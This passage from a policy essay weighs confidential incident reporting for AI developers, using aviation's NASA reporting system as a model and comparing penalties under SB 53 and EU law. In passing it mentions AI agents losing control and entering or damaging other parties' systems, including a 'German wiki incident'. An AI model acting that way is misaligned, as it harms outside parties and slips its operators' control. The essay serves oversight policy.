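Developers and many safety specialists argue that companies will report more, and more honestly, if they do not expect their reports to be made public. The best-known evidence for this comes from aviation.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore took over the reports in 1976.

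A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details, warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and puts many of the reports in a public database. If the person reported within ten days and the violation was not deliberate, the FAA generally imposes no penalty, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. The system has received more than two million reports.

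Secrecy only partly explains this success. The sociologist Michal Tamuz found in the 1980s that reports increased after the FAA introduced software that automatically detected when aircraft flew too close together. People who expected the FAA to catch them had more reason to seek the protection that came with reporting. Confidential reporting may therefore work best when the authority has a good chance of finding out anyway.

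The same point applies to AI companies. Suppose a developer faces a $1 million fine for hiding an incident and a 10% chance of being caught, so the expected fine is $100,000. If a public report would cost the company $5 million in lost business, it will hide the incident, but it may file a confidential report that costs only $50,000 in staff time. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is €600 million, and with the same 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is €60 million. Such a company has reason to report even if the report is public. The case for confidentiality is therefore stronger under SB 53, with its maximum of $1 million per violation, than under EU law.

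Aviation's confidentiality is also narrower than the AI laws'. It does not cover crimes or accidents, and a separate federal board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Aviation's confidentiality mainly protects individuals, who could lose their livelihood over an honest mistake, whereas SB 53 keeps a company's name from its customers. The public can also read detailed accounts of what went wrong in the cockpit, which are much more useful to other pilots than an annual total.

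AI law could make a similar distinction. Developers could confidentially report near misses inside their own systems, and the authority would publish what happened without naming the company. When an agent enters or damages someone else's system, the authority would also name the company, after a short delay for repairs. Most of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control might belong in the first group, and the German wiki incident in the second.

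Removing names from reports would protect a developer less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots could have misread a particular landing approach, but only a few companies can run a thousand agents on an unreleased model, so readers might guess which one it was. The authority could leave out more details, but other developers need many of them to prevent the same failure.

GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly. As in aviation, the protection could reduce or cancel the penalty for an honest mistake, but not for a deliberate breach or for anything the developer left out. A developer would then have reason to report everything it knew, because the penalty for an omission could exceed the penalty for the original mistake. But it would also have reason to hide a serious admission among hundreds of trivial ones, and the authority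 would need enough skilled staff to find it.
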